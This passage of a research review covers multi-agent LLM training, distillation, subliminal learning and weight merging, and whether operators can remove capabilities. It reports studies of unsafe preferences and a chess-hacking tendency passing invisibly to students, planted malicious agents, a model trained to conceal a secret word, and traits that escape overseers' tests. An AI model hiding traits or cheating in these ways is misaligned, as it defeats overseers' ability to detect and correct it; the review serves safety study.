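Some methods deliberately fit agents to each other. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Capability Gap*, train a planner that breaks a task into steps and a second agent that turns the steps into tool calls. The planner proposes several plans, and they measure how well the second agent predicts the correct tool calls from each plan. They train the planner to prefer the plan that makes those calls easiest to predict. Then they train the second agent on the planner's plans, with a stronger model correcting its mistakes, and repeat the process.

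The resulting pair improved on earlier methods by an average of 4.4% on kinds of tasks it had not trained on. So the fit between the agents carried over to new tasks, but this isn't evidence that it would carry over to new partners. The planner has learned to make plans that one particular agent can follow easily, and another agent may need different ones.

How much this matters probably depends on how the team divides its work. Su and Wu (2026) prove in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* that team training can need fewer examples than solo training when each agent's reward depends only on the question and its own part of the answer. The number of examples the team needs is then set by the hardest part. If an agent's reward also depends on what earlier agents wrote, the difficulties of the parts add up and the advantage shrinks.

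If the parts are independent, an agent's skill at its own part should survive any change of partner, although it may never have learned the rest of the job. If the parts depend on each other, the skill includes knowing how to respond to a partner's work, as it does for the path-planning pair and for the generator and its evaluator. Both pairs gained a lot from joint training. This is consistent with Su and Wu, who count the examples needed to learn a task, because a team can need many examples and still end up with a better strategy than its members would find alone.

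Training can make agents less dependent on one role. *Large Language Model Agent* (2025), a survey, describes a method called CORY in which models exchange roles as they train. Agents that have practised both roles should cope better when roles are swapped, though they might still need a partner in the other role. Learning to work with unfamiliar partners is harder. *Large Language Models over Networks* (2026) treats this as an unsolved problem and points out that joint training assumes a fixed team, while agents on a network often belong to different owners.

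## Distillation experiments: training one model on a team's output

Agents that train together can come to rely on each other because they never practise alone. Distillation avoids this by training one model, the student, to do the team's work by itself. The student can be a team member or a model that never took part.

Suppose the three agents that repair programs work through 10,000 faulty programs. The operator throws away the failed repairs and turns the rest into training examples. In each example the faulty program is the question, and the answer is either the final patch or the whole discussion that led to it. Training then adjusts the student's weights $\theta$ to reduce

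$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_t$ is the next token of the team's text, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the student gives that token, based on everything before it. The loss falls as the student becomes more likely to write what the team wrote. If the student is the patch-writer and the examples include the discussion, it learns to write the log-reader's diagnosis as well as its own patch.

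A student can also learn from the probabilities a teacher gave to the words it could have written. Where the log-reader wrote "memory leak", it may have given "race condition" almost the same probability, and a student that trains on both probabilities learns more from each word. Developers use this method to combine models that have never worked together. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two expert models, one for reasoning and agentic tasks and one for helpfulness and safety. The student writes its own attempts at a task, and training moves its probabilities towards those of the expert on that kind of task.

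### Three ways to distil a debate

In *AgentArk*, Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a model debate each question for up to three rounds. A separate model compared the final answers with the known solutions, and the researchers kept only reasoning that ended in the right answer. They favoured cases in which an agent corrected a mistake after criticism. This left about two million pieces of reasoning on 342,000 questions.

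They compared three ways of training a student model on this material. The simplest uses the team's final answer and the reasoning that led to it. Another gives the student up to three different correct solutions to the same question, so that it learns several ways to reach an answer.

The most elaborate method is meant to teach critique and revision. It uses a reward model trained to score individual steps of reasoning, with higher scores for steps that agree with the debate's consensus. The student then trains with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, with these scores as its reward. For a student with 8 billion parameters, this took 20 hours on eight processors, compared with six to eight hours on one processor for the simpler methods.

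The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K (school mathematics) and MedMCQA (medical exam questions). The teacher was a team of five Qwen3-32B agents, and each student learned from the team's debates about the same kind of question it was tested on. The "answer key" column shows the results of ordinary training on the correct answers alone, without the team's debates or any reasoning.

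| Test and student | Before | Answer key | Answers with reasoning | Varied solutions | Critique and revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: Qwen3-8B | 88.2 | 81.4 | 86.7 | 87.1 | 89.1 |
| GSM8K: Llama 3 8B | 75.3 | 63.6 | 75.8 | 77.8 | 76.9 |
| GSM8K: Gemma 7B | 51.1 | 56.6 | 63.2 | 66.3 | 63.1 |
| GSM8K: Qwen3-1.7B | 69.1 | 59.6 | 69.7 | 70.8 | 70.4 |
| GSM8K: Qwen3-0.6B | 41.9 | 37.9 | 39.0 | 48.7 | 42.8 |
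| MedMCQA: Qwen3-8B | 59.7 | 63.0 | 59.7 | 58.7 | 63.1 |
| MedMCQA: Llama 3 8B | 56.9 | 60.4 | 57.6 | 58.1 | 60.8 |
| MedMCQA: Gemma 7B | 49.3 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 48.1 | 50.8 |
| MedMCQA: Qwen3-1.7B | 42.3 | 49.5 | 43.7 | 42.5 | 44.5 |
| MedMCQA: Qwen3-0.6B | 32.2 | 38.9 | 32.9 | 32.1 | 34.4 |

Only critique and revision improved every student on both tests, though often by just a point or two. Varied solutions gave the largest gains in mathematics but made three of the five students slightly worse at medicine. Among the Qwen3 students, the smallest gained the most in mathematics, nearly 7 points with its best method, while the largest gained less than 1 point with its best. Luo, Jin and colleagues give no error bars, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

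In mathematics, the reasoning clearly matters, because training on the answer key alone made four of the five students worse. In medicine, training on the answer key alone worked about as well as the best distillation method for the two strongest students, and much better for the other three. Students may learn little more from a debate about a medical fact than from the answer itself.

Small students also seem to have trouble learning from a large team's output. When the researchers increased the number of debating agents from 5 to 10 and 20, Qwen3-8B improved modestly, but Qwen3-0.6B gained nothing and sometimes got worse. The larger student also did better on tasks very different from its training. After it learned from mathematics debates, its score for summarising meetings rose from 14.9 to 17.8.

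*AgentArk* lists as a finding that the size of the reward model matters more than the size of the student, but its figures don't support this. The small student's average mathematics score was 42.63 with either a 0.6-billion-parameter or an 8-billion-parameter reward model.

### Teamwork or just a better teacher

A student that learns from five copies of a much larger model may improve because the larger model is better at mathematics, whether or not the copies debate. Gemma 7B gained up to 15 points in the table, but it started 37 points behind Qwen3-8B and even further behind the 32-billion-parameter teacher.

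The cleanest comparison uses a team made from copies of the student, so the student has no stronger model to learn from. In this setup, the gains nearly vanished. Five copies of Qwen3-8B debated, and a sixth copy learned from them. The sixth copy scored 88.2 on GSM8K before training, 87.1 after training on answers and reasoning, 86.4 after training on varied solutions, and 88.4 after training on critique and revision. On MedMCQA, its score improved by at most 0.2 points.

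Luo, Jin and colleagues also replaced the debate with self-consistency, in which copies of Qwen3-32B answer independently and the majority answer is used. Qwen3-8B's GSM8K score then rose by less than half a point with each training method. Debate raised the score by 0.9 points with critique and revision, but lowered it with the two simpler methods. Communication between the agents therefore added at most half a point.

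The student models picked up some habits from debate. A judge model rated how well they checked their intermediate steps, and their score rose from 2.41 to 4.07 after training on critique and revision. Their accuracy rose far less, so a student can learn to check its work without catching many more mistakes.

*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* found that debate gives a richer training signal than a single round of majority voting. This doesn't have to conflict with *Debate or Vote*, which argued that discussion does not improve agents' beliefs on average. A transcript can show a student model how to use other agents' reasoning even when the discussion doesn't change the team's accuracy.

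### Members that learn from their own team

In *AgentArk*, most of the students had not been members of the team. In *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving Model Collaboration Systems*, Feng, Panaganti and colleagues (2026) trained every member of a team on the team's output, which is closer to a test of what a member keeps. The improved members then formed a new team, and the cycle ran up to three times.

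The experiments covered seven ways of collaborating, including sending each question to the most suitable model, debating, averaging the models' probabilities for the next token, and merging their weights into one model. Across 15 tasks, individual models improved by 8.0% on average and the teams they formed by 14.9%.

The cases behind these averages are very different. The table shows the average score of a team's three members before and after the loop, with a retention share calculated from the starting team's score. MMLU-redux is a corrected version of part of MMLU, and TableMWP contains math problems about tables.

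| Test and type of team | Members before | Starting team | Members after | Retention share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-redux, merged weights | 65.6 | 69.9 | 73.2 | 176% |
| MATH, merged weights | 77.4 | 71.4 | 83.3 | not meaningful |
| TableMWP, question routing | 58.9 | 64.8 | 61.6 | 45% |
| TableMWP, LLM Blender | 58.9 | 78.4 | 61.9 | 15% |

On MMLU-redux, the members ended up better than their original team. On TableMWP, they gained only 3 points from a team more than 19 points ahead of them. That team used LLM Blender, in which separately trained models rank the members' answers and combine the best ones. A member that learned from the blended answers did not have the ranking model when it worked alone.

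The 19-point gap is partly due to averaging, because at least one member was much weaker than the others. But the spread in their scores implies that even the best member scored no more than about 74, so the team still outscored every member.

On MATH, the merged team scored 6 points below its average member, yet the members gained 6 points after learning from it and its successors. Simply imitating a worse teacher can hardly explain that gain. The members also got several rounds of training on the relevant kinds of question, and Feng and colleagues kept the round that did best on a separate set of questions. A matched control would train each model on its own answers for the same number of rounds. The loop did 7.7% better on average than three other methods that train or refine models in groups, but those comparisons don't show what a model would have gained alone.

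If the members started out as specialists, training them all on the same output may also make them more alike. The researchers tried to prevent this by mixing the team's answers with equal amounts of the best member's answers and the student's own. Training on this mixture worked 4.67% better than training on the team's answers alone.

The best members improved too. In a team of three general-purpose models that learned from debate, the top score on MATH rose from 81.7 to 84.3.

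In *Internalizing Multi-Agent Reasoning for Accurate and Efficient LLM-based Recommendation* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a student model also outperformed its team. The team's agents used tools to recommend products, and a single compact model trained on records of their work did 8.7% to 39.5% better. A student can avoid some of its team's errors if the records it trains on are better than the team's typical work.

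### A debate inside one model

In *Latent Agents*, Yi, Mueller and Lee (2026) trained one model in two stages to conduct a debate by itself. The model first learned the structure of a debate. Changing rewards and a shrinking length limit then trained it to reach the answer in fewer words. Across several models and benchmarks, this method matched or beat an explicit debate while using up to 93% fewer tokens.

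The researchers then looked for the debaters inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A direction in this space is a particular pattern of increases and decreases, and researchers can add or subtract it while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the original list of activations, $v$ is the direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. This is called steering. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens whatever the direction represents, and a negative one suppresses it. Yi and colleagues found separate directions for the perspectives of different agents in the debate.

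They also trained malicious agents into the model and then suppressed them with negative steering. This reduced the model's general performance less than steering the original, undistilled model did. An agent's contribution can therefore remain somewhat separate in a student's weights, even after the debate has ended. But the researchers knew what to look for because they had planted the malicious agents, and an operator searching for an ability that nobody had recorded would not have that information. Steering also leaves the weights unchanged, so the suppressed behaviour can return when the operator turns the steering off.

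### Team transcripts as training data

Records of a team's work can train a student model long after the team has disbanded. Luo and colleagues' survey of agent distillation describes methods that store records of agents at work so that developers can filter, rebalance and reuse them. One of these, AgentTuning, mixes such records with general instructions. The records cover only situations the teachers met, so a student may fail to recover from a mistake the teachers never made.

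In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026), four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, worked separately on the same computing tasks. The researchers then trained two smaller Qwen3 models on records of the tasks that all four had solved. The same procedure would work with a team's records.

Transcripts could also enter training data by accident. If the repair team works in a public code repository, its patches and comments stay there for anyone to collect. A company might train a model on its own logs without checking which came from teams. A later model could then learn from a collaboration its developer doesn't know about.

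Research on subliminal learning suggests that developers can't always keep an unwanted skill or preference out of a student by deleting every transcript that shows it. In subliminal learning, a student acquires a trait of its teacher from data that appears unrelated to that trait.

### A preference hidden in numbers

Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the best-known experiment, by Cloud and colleagues. They told a teacher model in its prompt that it loved a certain animal, then asked it to continue sequences of random numbers. They kept 10,000 outputs that contained only correctly formatted numbers. They then trained a student, starting from the same model, to continue these sequences without showing it the prompt about the animal. They trained a control student on numbers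 that the same model had written without the prompt.

The students then named their favourite animal, and several of the teachers' preferences had carried over. The researchers extended the experiment to politicians and found a larger effect. In the most striking case, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student of a teacher that preferred Trump named him in about 78%.

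The teacher's preference existed only in its context, but training another model on the teacher's numbers put the preference into that model's weights. This matters for what agents keep after a collaboration.

The transfer is erratic, however. Some students became less likely to name the animal their teacher preferred, and one of the three models tested, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students' preferences for similar things often rise more than the preference the teacher had. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models that process images, and the largest effect was about 10 percentage points.

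Models can also pick up traits from ordinary text. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found that a student model picked up a teacher's preference from faithful paraphrases, even when their content contradicted that preference. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) found that a student picked up a teacher agent's preference for an unsafe action from records of safe tasks, even after a filter had removed suspicious keywords.

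### Skills as well as preferences

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a capability can pass in the same way. They trained a teacher model to count letters in lists of words, then had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions. They removed anything about letters or spelling and trained a copy of the original model on the remaining answers.

The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control trained on the original model's answers scored 26.6%. When training changed only the attention layers (the parts of a model that combine information from different words), the student reached 59.8% and its teacher 95.2%. Measured like the retention share, the student's gain in this second case was 48% of its teacher's, though its training text never mentioned counting letters.

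A skill that the student lacked was harder to pass on. The researchers trained a teacher to predict the output of a small random neural network, an arbitrary rule that no model could have seen in earlier training. The teacher's predictions explained 92% of the variation in the outputs. The predictions of a student trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated words explained 38%, compared with 27% for the best linear formula. A student trained on the words alone learned to answer in the right format, but its predictions explained none of the variation.

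A tendency to cheat also transferred from teacher to student. After training on a cheating teacher's probabilities for number sequences, students tried to hack a chess game in 58.3% of attempts, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Dubiński and colleagues regard their results as proof that such transfer can happen, but do not estimate how often it would happen in ordinary training.

### How much depends on a shared base model

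In most of these experiments, teacher and student start from the same base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, describe a theoretical argument by Cloud and colleagues for why this should help. In simplified form, suppose that training changed the teacher's weights by a small amount $\delta$. On any unrelated input, its output now differs from the student's by about $J\delta$, where $J$ records how the output responds to each weight. A small training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J \delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

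$$\delta^\top (\eta J^\top J \delta) = \eta \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The overlap can't be negative, so the student never moves directly away from what the teacher learned, whatever the input is about. If the two models start with different weights, $J$ is different for each and this is no longer guaranteed.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, give a related explanation of how a student picks up a preference that a prompt gave its teacher. The prompt acts much like a steering direction, and the student learns a similar direction from the teacher's output. A student built on a different model does not pick up the preference, because different models represent the same concept differently. This explanation fits preferences better than skills. In the letter-counting experiment, the best single direction that Dubiński and colleagues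 could find reached 48.8%, while the best student reached 59.8%.

In that experiment, Nemotron 3 Nano, a student from another model family, gained almost nothing from training on the Qwen teacher's answers. It scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control. The model was able to learn letter counting, since direct training raised its score to 80.9%.

A shared base is not necessary, though. Tang and colleagues counted how often a student favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did. In one family of small models, this happened in 97% of runs with the same base and 19% of runs in which both the starting weights and the order of the training data differed. In those runs, the typical increase was 35.3 percentage points with the same base and only 0.8 with a different one.

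Transfer between different models was more reliable when students learned from the teacher's probabilities, occurring in 26 of 30 pairs. But those probabilities include the chance of writing the animal's name, so the information is less hidden than in a list of numbers. In one pair of models of different sizes, transfer almost disappeared when the researchers removed animal names from the training signal.

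Many teams consist of copies of one model, so this condition would often hold if an operator trained another copy on the team's transcripts. But the experiments all used a single teacher with a trait researchers had chosen, and a team's unrecorded skill might leave a weaker trace.

The training method may also matter. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect only when they trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, and not when they trained the whole model. However, Tang and colleagues got transfer when they trained a whole model, though a very small one.

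Nief and colleagues also found that a student can show less of what it has learned when its prompt differs from the one used in training. One student of a wolf-loving teacher named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the prompt matched the training prompt, but in only 12.9% when the prompt was empty. An overseer who tested that student only with an empty prompt could easily miss the preference.

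## Weight merging: combining separately trained agents and taking them apart

Distillation trains a student model on a team's text or probabilities. Weight merging skips that training and uses arithmetic to combine the weights of several separately trained agents into one model. The operator may later want to undo the merge, for example to remove one agent's contribution. Whether that is possible depends largely on which files the operator saved before merging.

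### Task vectors and averages

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced the task vector, the difference between a model's weights after and before training on a task:

$$\tau_t = \theta_t - \theta_0$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the base model's weights and $\theta_t$ is its weights after training on task $t$. The simplest way to merge $N$ agents is to add the average of their task vectors to the base model:

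$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \tau_t$$

Suppose the log-reader, the patch-writer and the tester start from the same base model and train separately. One weight is 0.50 in the base model. Training raises it to 0.59 in the patch-writer and leaves it at 0.50 in the other two. The patch-writer's task vector therefore has 0.09 in that position and the others have 0. Averaging the three vectors gives 0.03, so the merged weight is 0.53. The merged model has lost two thirds of the patch-writer's change, although neither of the other agents needed a different value. If all three agents had raised the weight by 0.09, the merged model would have kept the whole change.

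Agents can be merged only if they share an architecture, so that every weight in one has a counterpart in the others. Ilharco and colleagues also merged only models that had started from the same weights. A team made of copies of one model meets both conditions.

Merging often works well despite the losses. Ilharco and colleagues added task vectors from a set of eight image classification tasks and scaled the sum by a factor chosen on held-out data. Merging two models kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average, and merging all eight kept 91.2%. The task vectors were nearly at right angles to one another, which may be why they interfered so little. *Command A* (2025), a report on a model from the company Cohere, describes separate teams building experts in different domains and merging them into one model that performs nearly as well as the experts.

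### Agents trained by reinforcement learning

Averaging may work less well for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Yuan, Shi and colleagues examined three such agents, all trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (January 2026). Training had changed 3.2% of the weights in the coding agent, 46.2% in the tool-using agent and 54.3% in the memory agent, which answers questions about long documents.

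Yuan and colleagues call a change shared if at least two agents changed the same weight, and unique if only one did. Unique changes made up 6.3% of the coding agent's changes, 40.8% of the tool agent's and 47.5% of the memory agent's. When the researchers added only one agent's unique changes to the base model, the model improved at that agent's tasks and got hardly any worse at the others. When they shrank each of those changes to a third of its size, as averaging three agents would, much of the improvement disappeared.

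Their method, Reinforced Agent Merging, averages a shared change over only the agents that made it. It keeps each unique change whole and then multiplies it by

$$\lambda_t = 1 + r \cdot \min(\rho_t, \alpha)$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the number of agent $t$'s shared changes divided by the number of its unique ones, $r$ is 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 2. Strengthening an agent's unique changes is meant to make up for what its shared changes lose in averaging. The coding agent has about 15 shared changes for every unique one, so the cap of 2 applies and its factor is 1.2. A unique change of 0.09 then becomes 0.108 in the merged model, compared with 0.03 under plain averaging. The formula assumes that all weights matter about equally, which the researchers acknowledge is a simplification.

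The table gives average scores on a wide set of tests. "One scale for all" means adding the three task vectors and multiplying the sum by a single factor, as Ilharco and colleagues did.

| Tasks | Base model | Specialist | One scale for all | Reinforced Agent Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 41.1 | 50.9 | 48.5 | 49.0 |
| Tool use | 66.3 | 77.7 | 72.9 | 77.5 |
| Long documents | 50.1 | 78.4 | 66.9 | 77.6 |

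The merged model kept 97% of the specialist's gain over the base model in tool use and long documents, while the simpler merge kept 57% and 59%. The two methods were closer in coding, at 81% and 76%. That fits the explanation, because the coding agent had few unique changes to lose.

Yuan and colleagues emphasise a narrower set of twelve tests, on which the merged model beat the relevant specialist eight times, tied twice and lost twice. It solved 40.2% of LiveBench's coding problems, against the coding agent's 37.7%, and scored 82.0 on documents of 64,000 tokens, against the memory agent's 77.3. Its most striking win, 70.8 to 58.3, was on a test that requires several tool calls at once. But every score on that test is a multiple of one twenty-fourth, so the test seems to have only 24 questions, and the merged model got three more of them right. The value of 0.1 for $r$ was also the best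 of five that the researchers tried on these same twelve tests. On the wider set, the specialists are slightly ahead in all three domains, so the merged model is roughly as good as they are.

The coding agent had been trained alongside a unit tester, so part of what was merged came from an earlier collaboration. It scored 37.7% on LiveBench, up from the base model's 28.4%, and the merged model kept that gain. It is unclear how much of the gain came from training with the tester, because Yuan and colleagues had no coding agent trained without one. The memory agent's score makes this harder to judge, since it solved 39.3% of the same problems, more than the coding agent.

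### Merging the stages of one agent's training

An operator can also train one agent on several tasks in turn and merge the versions saved along the way. In *ACLArena* (September 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, then search, then customer service for an online shop, and finally instruction following. Training on later tasks damaged earlier skills, and the researchers compared ways to repair them.

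| Model | Mathematics | Search | Shop | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate specialist for each task | 25.8 | 49.9 | 33.2 | 86.2 |
| Final version after all four stages | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |
| Equal average of the four versions | 14.8 | 39.0 | 11.8 | 74.6 |
| Final version after distillation from all four | 21.3 | 45.2 | 27.7 | 84.6 |
| Shared model with a separate adapter for each task | 21.0 | 49.7 | 32.9 | 85.0 |

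Averaging recovered some mathematics and search but cost more than half of the shop score. Distillation beat it on all four tests.

This is not the same as merging separately trained agents, because each saved version contains the changes from earlier stages. If $\delta_1$ to $\delta_4$ are the changes made in the four stages, the equal average is

$$\theta_0 + \delta_1 + \tfrac{3}{4}\delta_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta_3 + \tfrac{1}{4}\delta_4$$

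The mathematics score is 11 points below the specialist's, even though the changes from mathematics training keep their full strength. The later changes must be interfering with the earlier ones, because dilution cannot explain that loss.

Wang and colleagues also tried different weights in the average, with the base model included as a fifth model. Equal weights gave the best overall result, a mean of 31.6 across the four tests. Giving the mathematics version 60% of the weight raised the mathematics score from 10.6 to 18.1, but halved the search score from 37.0 to 18.5 and cut the shop score from 11.1 to 2.0. Giving 60% to the instruction-following version raised the instruction-following score from 67.8 to 79.5, but cut the mathematics score to 0.8.

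In this second experiment, an equal mix of the four versions without the base model scored 10.3 on search, but what appears to be the same recipe scored 39.0 in the main comparison. Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference, so the individual numbers may be unreliable.

### When parts of a model depend on each other

Merging can also fail because training has fitted two parts of a model to each other. Suppose one model doubles a number in its first layer and halves it in its second, while another halves it first and then doubles it. Both return the original number. Averaging their weights layer by layer gives a model that multiplies by 1.25 in each layer, so it returns a number 56% too large.

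Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Train Together or Merge Later?*, found this problem in models that control robots. Four merging methods averaged 17.0% success on 18 kitchen tasks when each expert had adapted the layers that translate between physical movements and the model's internal representation, and 52.8% when those layers were unchanged in every expert. The individual experts performed about equally well in both cases. The two agents in *Stronger-MAS* that failed after swapping roles had a similar dependence, but between models rather than within one.

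The same experiment tested whether later improvements survive a merge. Reinforcement learning on each task separately raised the experts' average success rate from 65.6% to 76.2%. Five ordinary merging methods preserved between 1.3 and 6.7 of those 10.6 points. A single model trained on all the tasks together gained only 2.6 points in a similar number of training steps. Zhang and colleagues' method preserved the most, 9.4 points. It uses the instruction and the first camera image to select the experts that seem relevant, often just one, and merges only those.

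That method and the separate adapters in *ACLArena* both keep each expert's changes in a separate file, so the operator can easily remove an expert's changes by no longer loading that file. An ordinary merge leaves only one set of weights, so the operator can't remove an expert's changes this way.

### Abilities that nobody trained

Researchers had trained the abilities in these experiments and knew how to test them. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, studied what happens to abilities that appear as side effects of training. They used models trained on bad medical or financial advice that had also begun to give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

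Merging the medical and financial models in equal parts left the broad misbehaviour at 95% of its expected level in one model family and 92% in the other. Merging the medical model with a harmless one in equal parts reduced it to 1% and 0%. The broad misbehaviour also faded faster than the behaviour the model had been trained on. One merged model that was 40% harmless model kept 37% of its tendency to give bad medical advice but only 10% of its broad misbehaviour. An overseer who tested only for broad misbehaviour might wrongly conclude that the merge had made the model safe.

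Training a model on two tasks together can improve an ability more than merging models trained on each task separately. Zhou and Rodolà tested models that answer questions about another model's internal activations. One had trained to classify activations, one to answer questions about hidden instructions, and one to do both. The test was to find a secret word that another model had been trained to conceal, a task none of them had practised. The jointly trained model succeeded 23.7% of the time, compared with at most 9.5% for the single-task models and 12.6% for any merge of the two.

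The reason seems to be that joint training changed the weights in ways that neither separate training did. The best combination of the two separate task vectors reproduced only 37% of the joint one, measured by squared length. Adding just the leftover part to the base model gave a 0% success rate, but adding it to the best combination restored the full 23.7%. Part of a weight change can therefore be essential to an ability even if it doesn't produce that ability on its own.

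Merging sometimes seems to produce a new capability. *Merging Continual Pretraining Models for Domain-Specialized LLMs* (2025) describes a case where a finance model misread a figure in a table and a mathematics model reasoned about the wrong subject. The merged model found both figures and calculated the answer correctly. Each original model plausibly supplied half of what the question required. But this is a single case, chosen as an illustration.

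*Model Merging to Evolution* (2026) counted such cases. It repeatedly merged and selected models, then tested the final one on questions that all the original experts had failed. The final model correctly answered 13.95% of these questions on ARC-C, a multiple-choice science test. The questions usually have four options, so random guessing would have done better, and the result is no evidence of a new ability. The 2.26% on MATH is more convincing because the answers are hard to guess, but an expert might have solved some of those problems on a second attempt.

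### Taking an agent out by subtraction

If the operator merged three agents by plain averaging, removing one of them is simple arithmetic:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} - \tfrac{1}{3}\tau_A = \theta_0 + \tfrac{1}{3}(\tau_B + \tau_C)$$

In the earlier example, subtracting 0.03 from the merged weight of 0.53 gives back 0.50. The result is exact, but the operator must have agent A's task vector and know how the merge was done.

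The merged weights do not contain enough information to work out the vector. Suppose a weight was 0.50 in the base model and is 0.54 after the merge. The three agents' changes must add up to 0.12, but they could be 0.09, 0.03 and 0, or 0.04 each, or 0.30, −0.10 and −0.08. The same is true of every other weight in the model.

*Learning to Recover Task Experts from a Multi-Task Merged Model* (2026) turns a merged model back into one of the specialists it was made from by multiplying its weights by a factor and adding a learned offset. The right offset can turn any model into any other model of the same shape, so the offset has to supply whatever information about the specialist the merged weights have lost.

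Even subtracting an agent's changes exactly may not remove the ability from the merged model. In the merge by Yuan and colleagues, the memory agent was slightly better at LiveBench problems than the coding agent, so removing the coding agent's changes would probably leave a model that still writes programs better than the base model.

Researchers have mostly used subtraction to weaken an ability that the base model already has. They train a copy of the model to do more of the unwanted thing, calculate the task vector and subtract it from the original model. For example, Ilharco and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector. This reduced the share of its outputs that were toxic from 4.8% to 0.8% and made it only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

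They also tried to make an image model forget eight classification tasks. Its average accuracy on them fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on a ninth, unrelated task fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random change of the same size did equal damage to the unrelated task but hardly affected the other eight, so the direction of the task vector was what mattered. (Unlearning by further training pushed the eight tasks down to 3.9%, but it also reduced the unrelated one to 16.3%.)

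Later results with a larger language model were more mixed. In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) subtracted a toxicity vector from LLaMA2-7B. Its toxicity score fell from 51.4 to 17.3 on one test but only from 79.1 to 73.1 on another, and its average on reasoning and knowledge tests fell from 35.9 to 31.5. They attributed these problems to changes that the toxicity vector shared with other kinds of training. When they subtracted only the part of the vector that it didn't share with vectors from seven unrelated models, the second toxicity score fell to 32.1 and the reasoning and knowledge average stayed above 34. This method works better, but it requires even more saved task vectors.

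Removing several things in turn is harder than removing one. According to *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026), a single subtraction does less damage than some other removal methods, but the damage accumulates with repeated subtractions.

An operator who has no task vector may be able to estimate one from examples. *Unmerge* (Tang, Tan and Khanna, 2026) runs examples of what the model should forget and what it should keep through the network. In each layer, it finds the main directions in which the activations for the unwanted examples lie. It then calculates a weight change that acts along those directions and avoids the ones used by the examples to keep, and subtracts it. The paper tests this mainly on image classifiers, with a preliminary test on a language model. The method fails when the unwanted examples have no directions of their own, as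 with a random selection of training images, but it can detect this before changing the model.

An ability that appears only in the merged model has no original task vector to subtract. Suppose merging the log-reader with the patch-writer produces a model that can find security holes, which neither could do before. The merged model differs from the base model by half of each agent's task vector, and neither vector came from training on security holes. Subtracting one agent's share might remove the new ability, but it would also remove that agent's other skills. If the operator knows the new ability exists, they could train a copy to find security holes and subtract the resulting vector, or collect examples and estimate one.

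The leftover part that Zhou and Rodolà found in their jointly trained model is the closest thing to a vector for such an ability. They could calculate it only because they had the two separately trained models for comparison. Without the leftover part, the jointly trained model still found the secret word 9.7% of the time.

If the operator instead deletes the merged model and goes back to the two original agents, neither can find security holes. But anyone who has both agents' weights can repeat the same merge and get an identical model, including the ability that nobody recorded.

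## Tests of removal: does splitting or isolating agents take the capability away?

Deleting a merged model achieves little if somebody can merge the same files again. Splitting up a team of agents has a similar weakness, since the members may keep working and may meet again. How much capability a split removes depends on where the gained capability resided and how the collaboration ended.

### Five ways to end a collaboration

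The table follows one member of a team, such as the patch-writer. Each row is something an operator can do to end the collaboration, assuming the operator does nothing else. Each column is a place where the gain could be.

| Ending | Weights | Context | External memory | Partners | Rules of interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disband the team | Stays | Goes when the session closes | Stays if the agent can still open it | Goes | Goes, though the code may survive |
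| Cut communication | Stays | Stays | Private files stay, shared ones go | Goes | Goes, except for voting |
| Clear context | Stays | Goes | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Delete external memory | Stays | Stays until the session closes | Goes if there are no other copies | Stays | Stays unless it was in the deleted files |
| Restore earlier weights | Goes | Stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |

The operator disbands the team by stopping the program that runs it and starting the patch-writer alone. The patch-writer loses what its partners supplied, such as test results, but keeps anything in its weights or in files it can still open.

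Cutting communication is milder because the sessions stay open, so the patch-writer can keep using what it has already read. An outside program can also still count the agents' votes, because voting doesn't require them to talk.

Agents in separate sandboxes are also less isolated than they seem. In the Fermat project that Martin and colleagues describe, the agents shared files through a gateway, and blocking that access would have cut them off from each other. But each sandbox also contained a copy of the repository, so a newly isolated agent would still have had the team's work up to the copy's last update.

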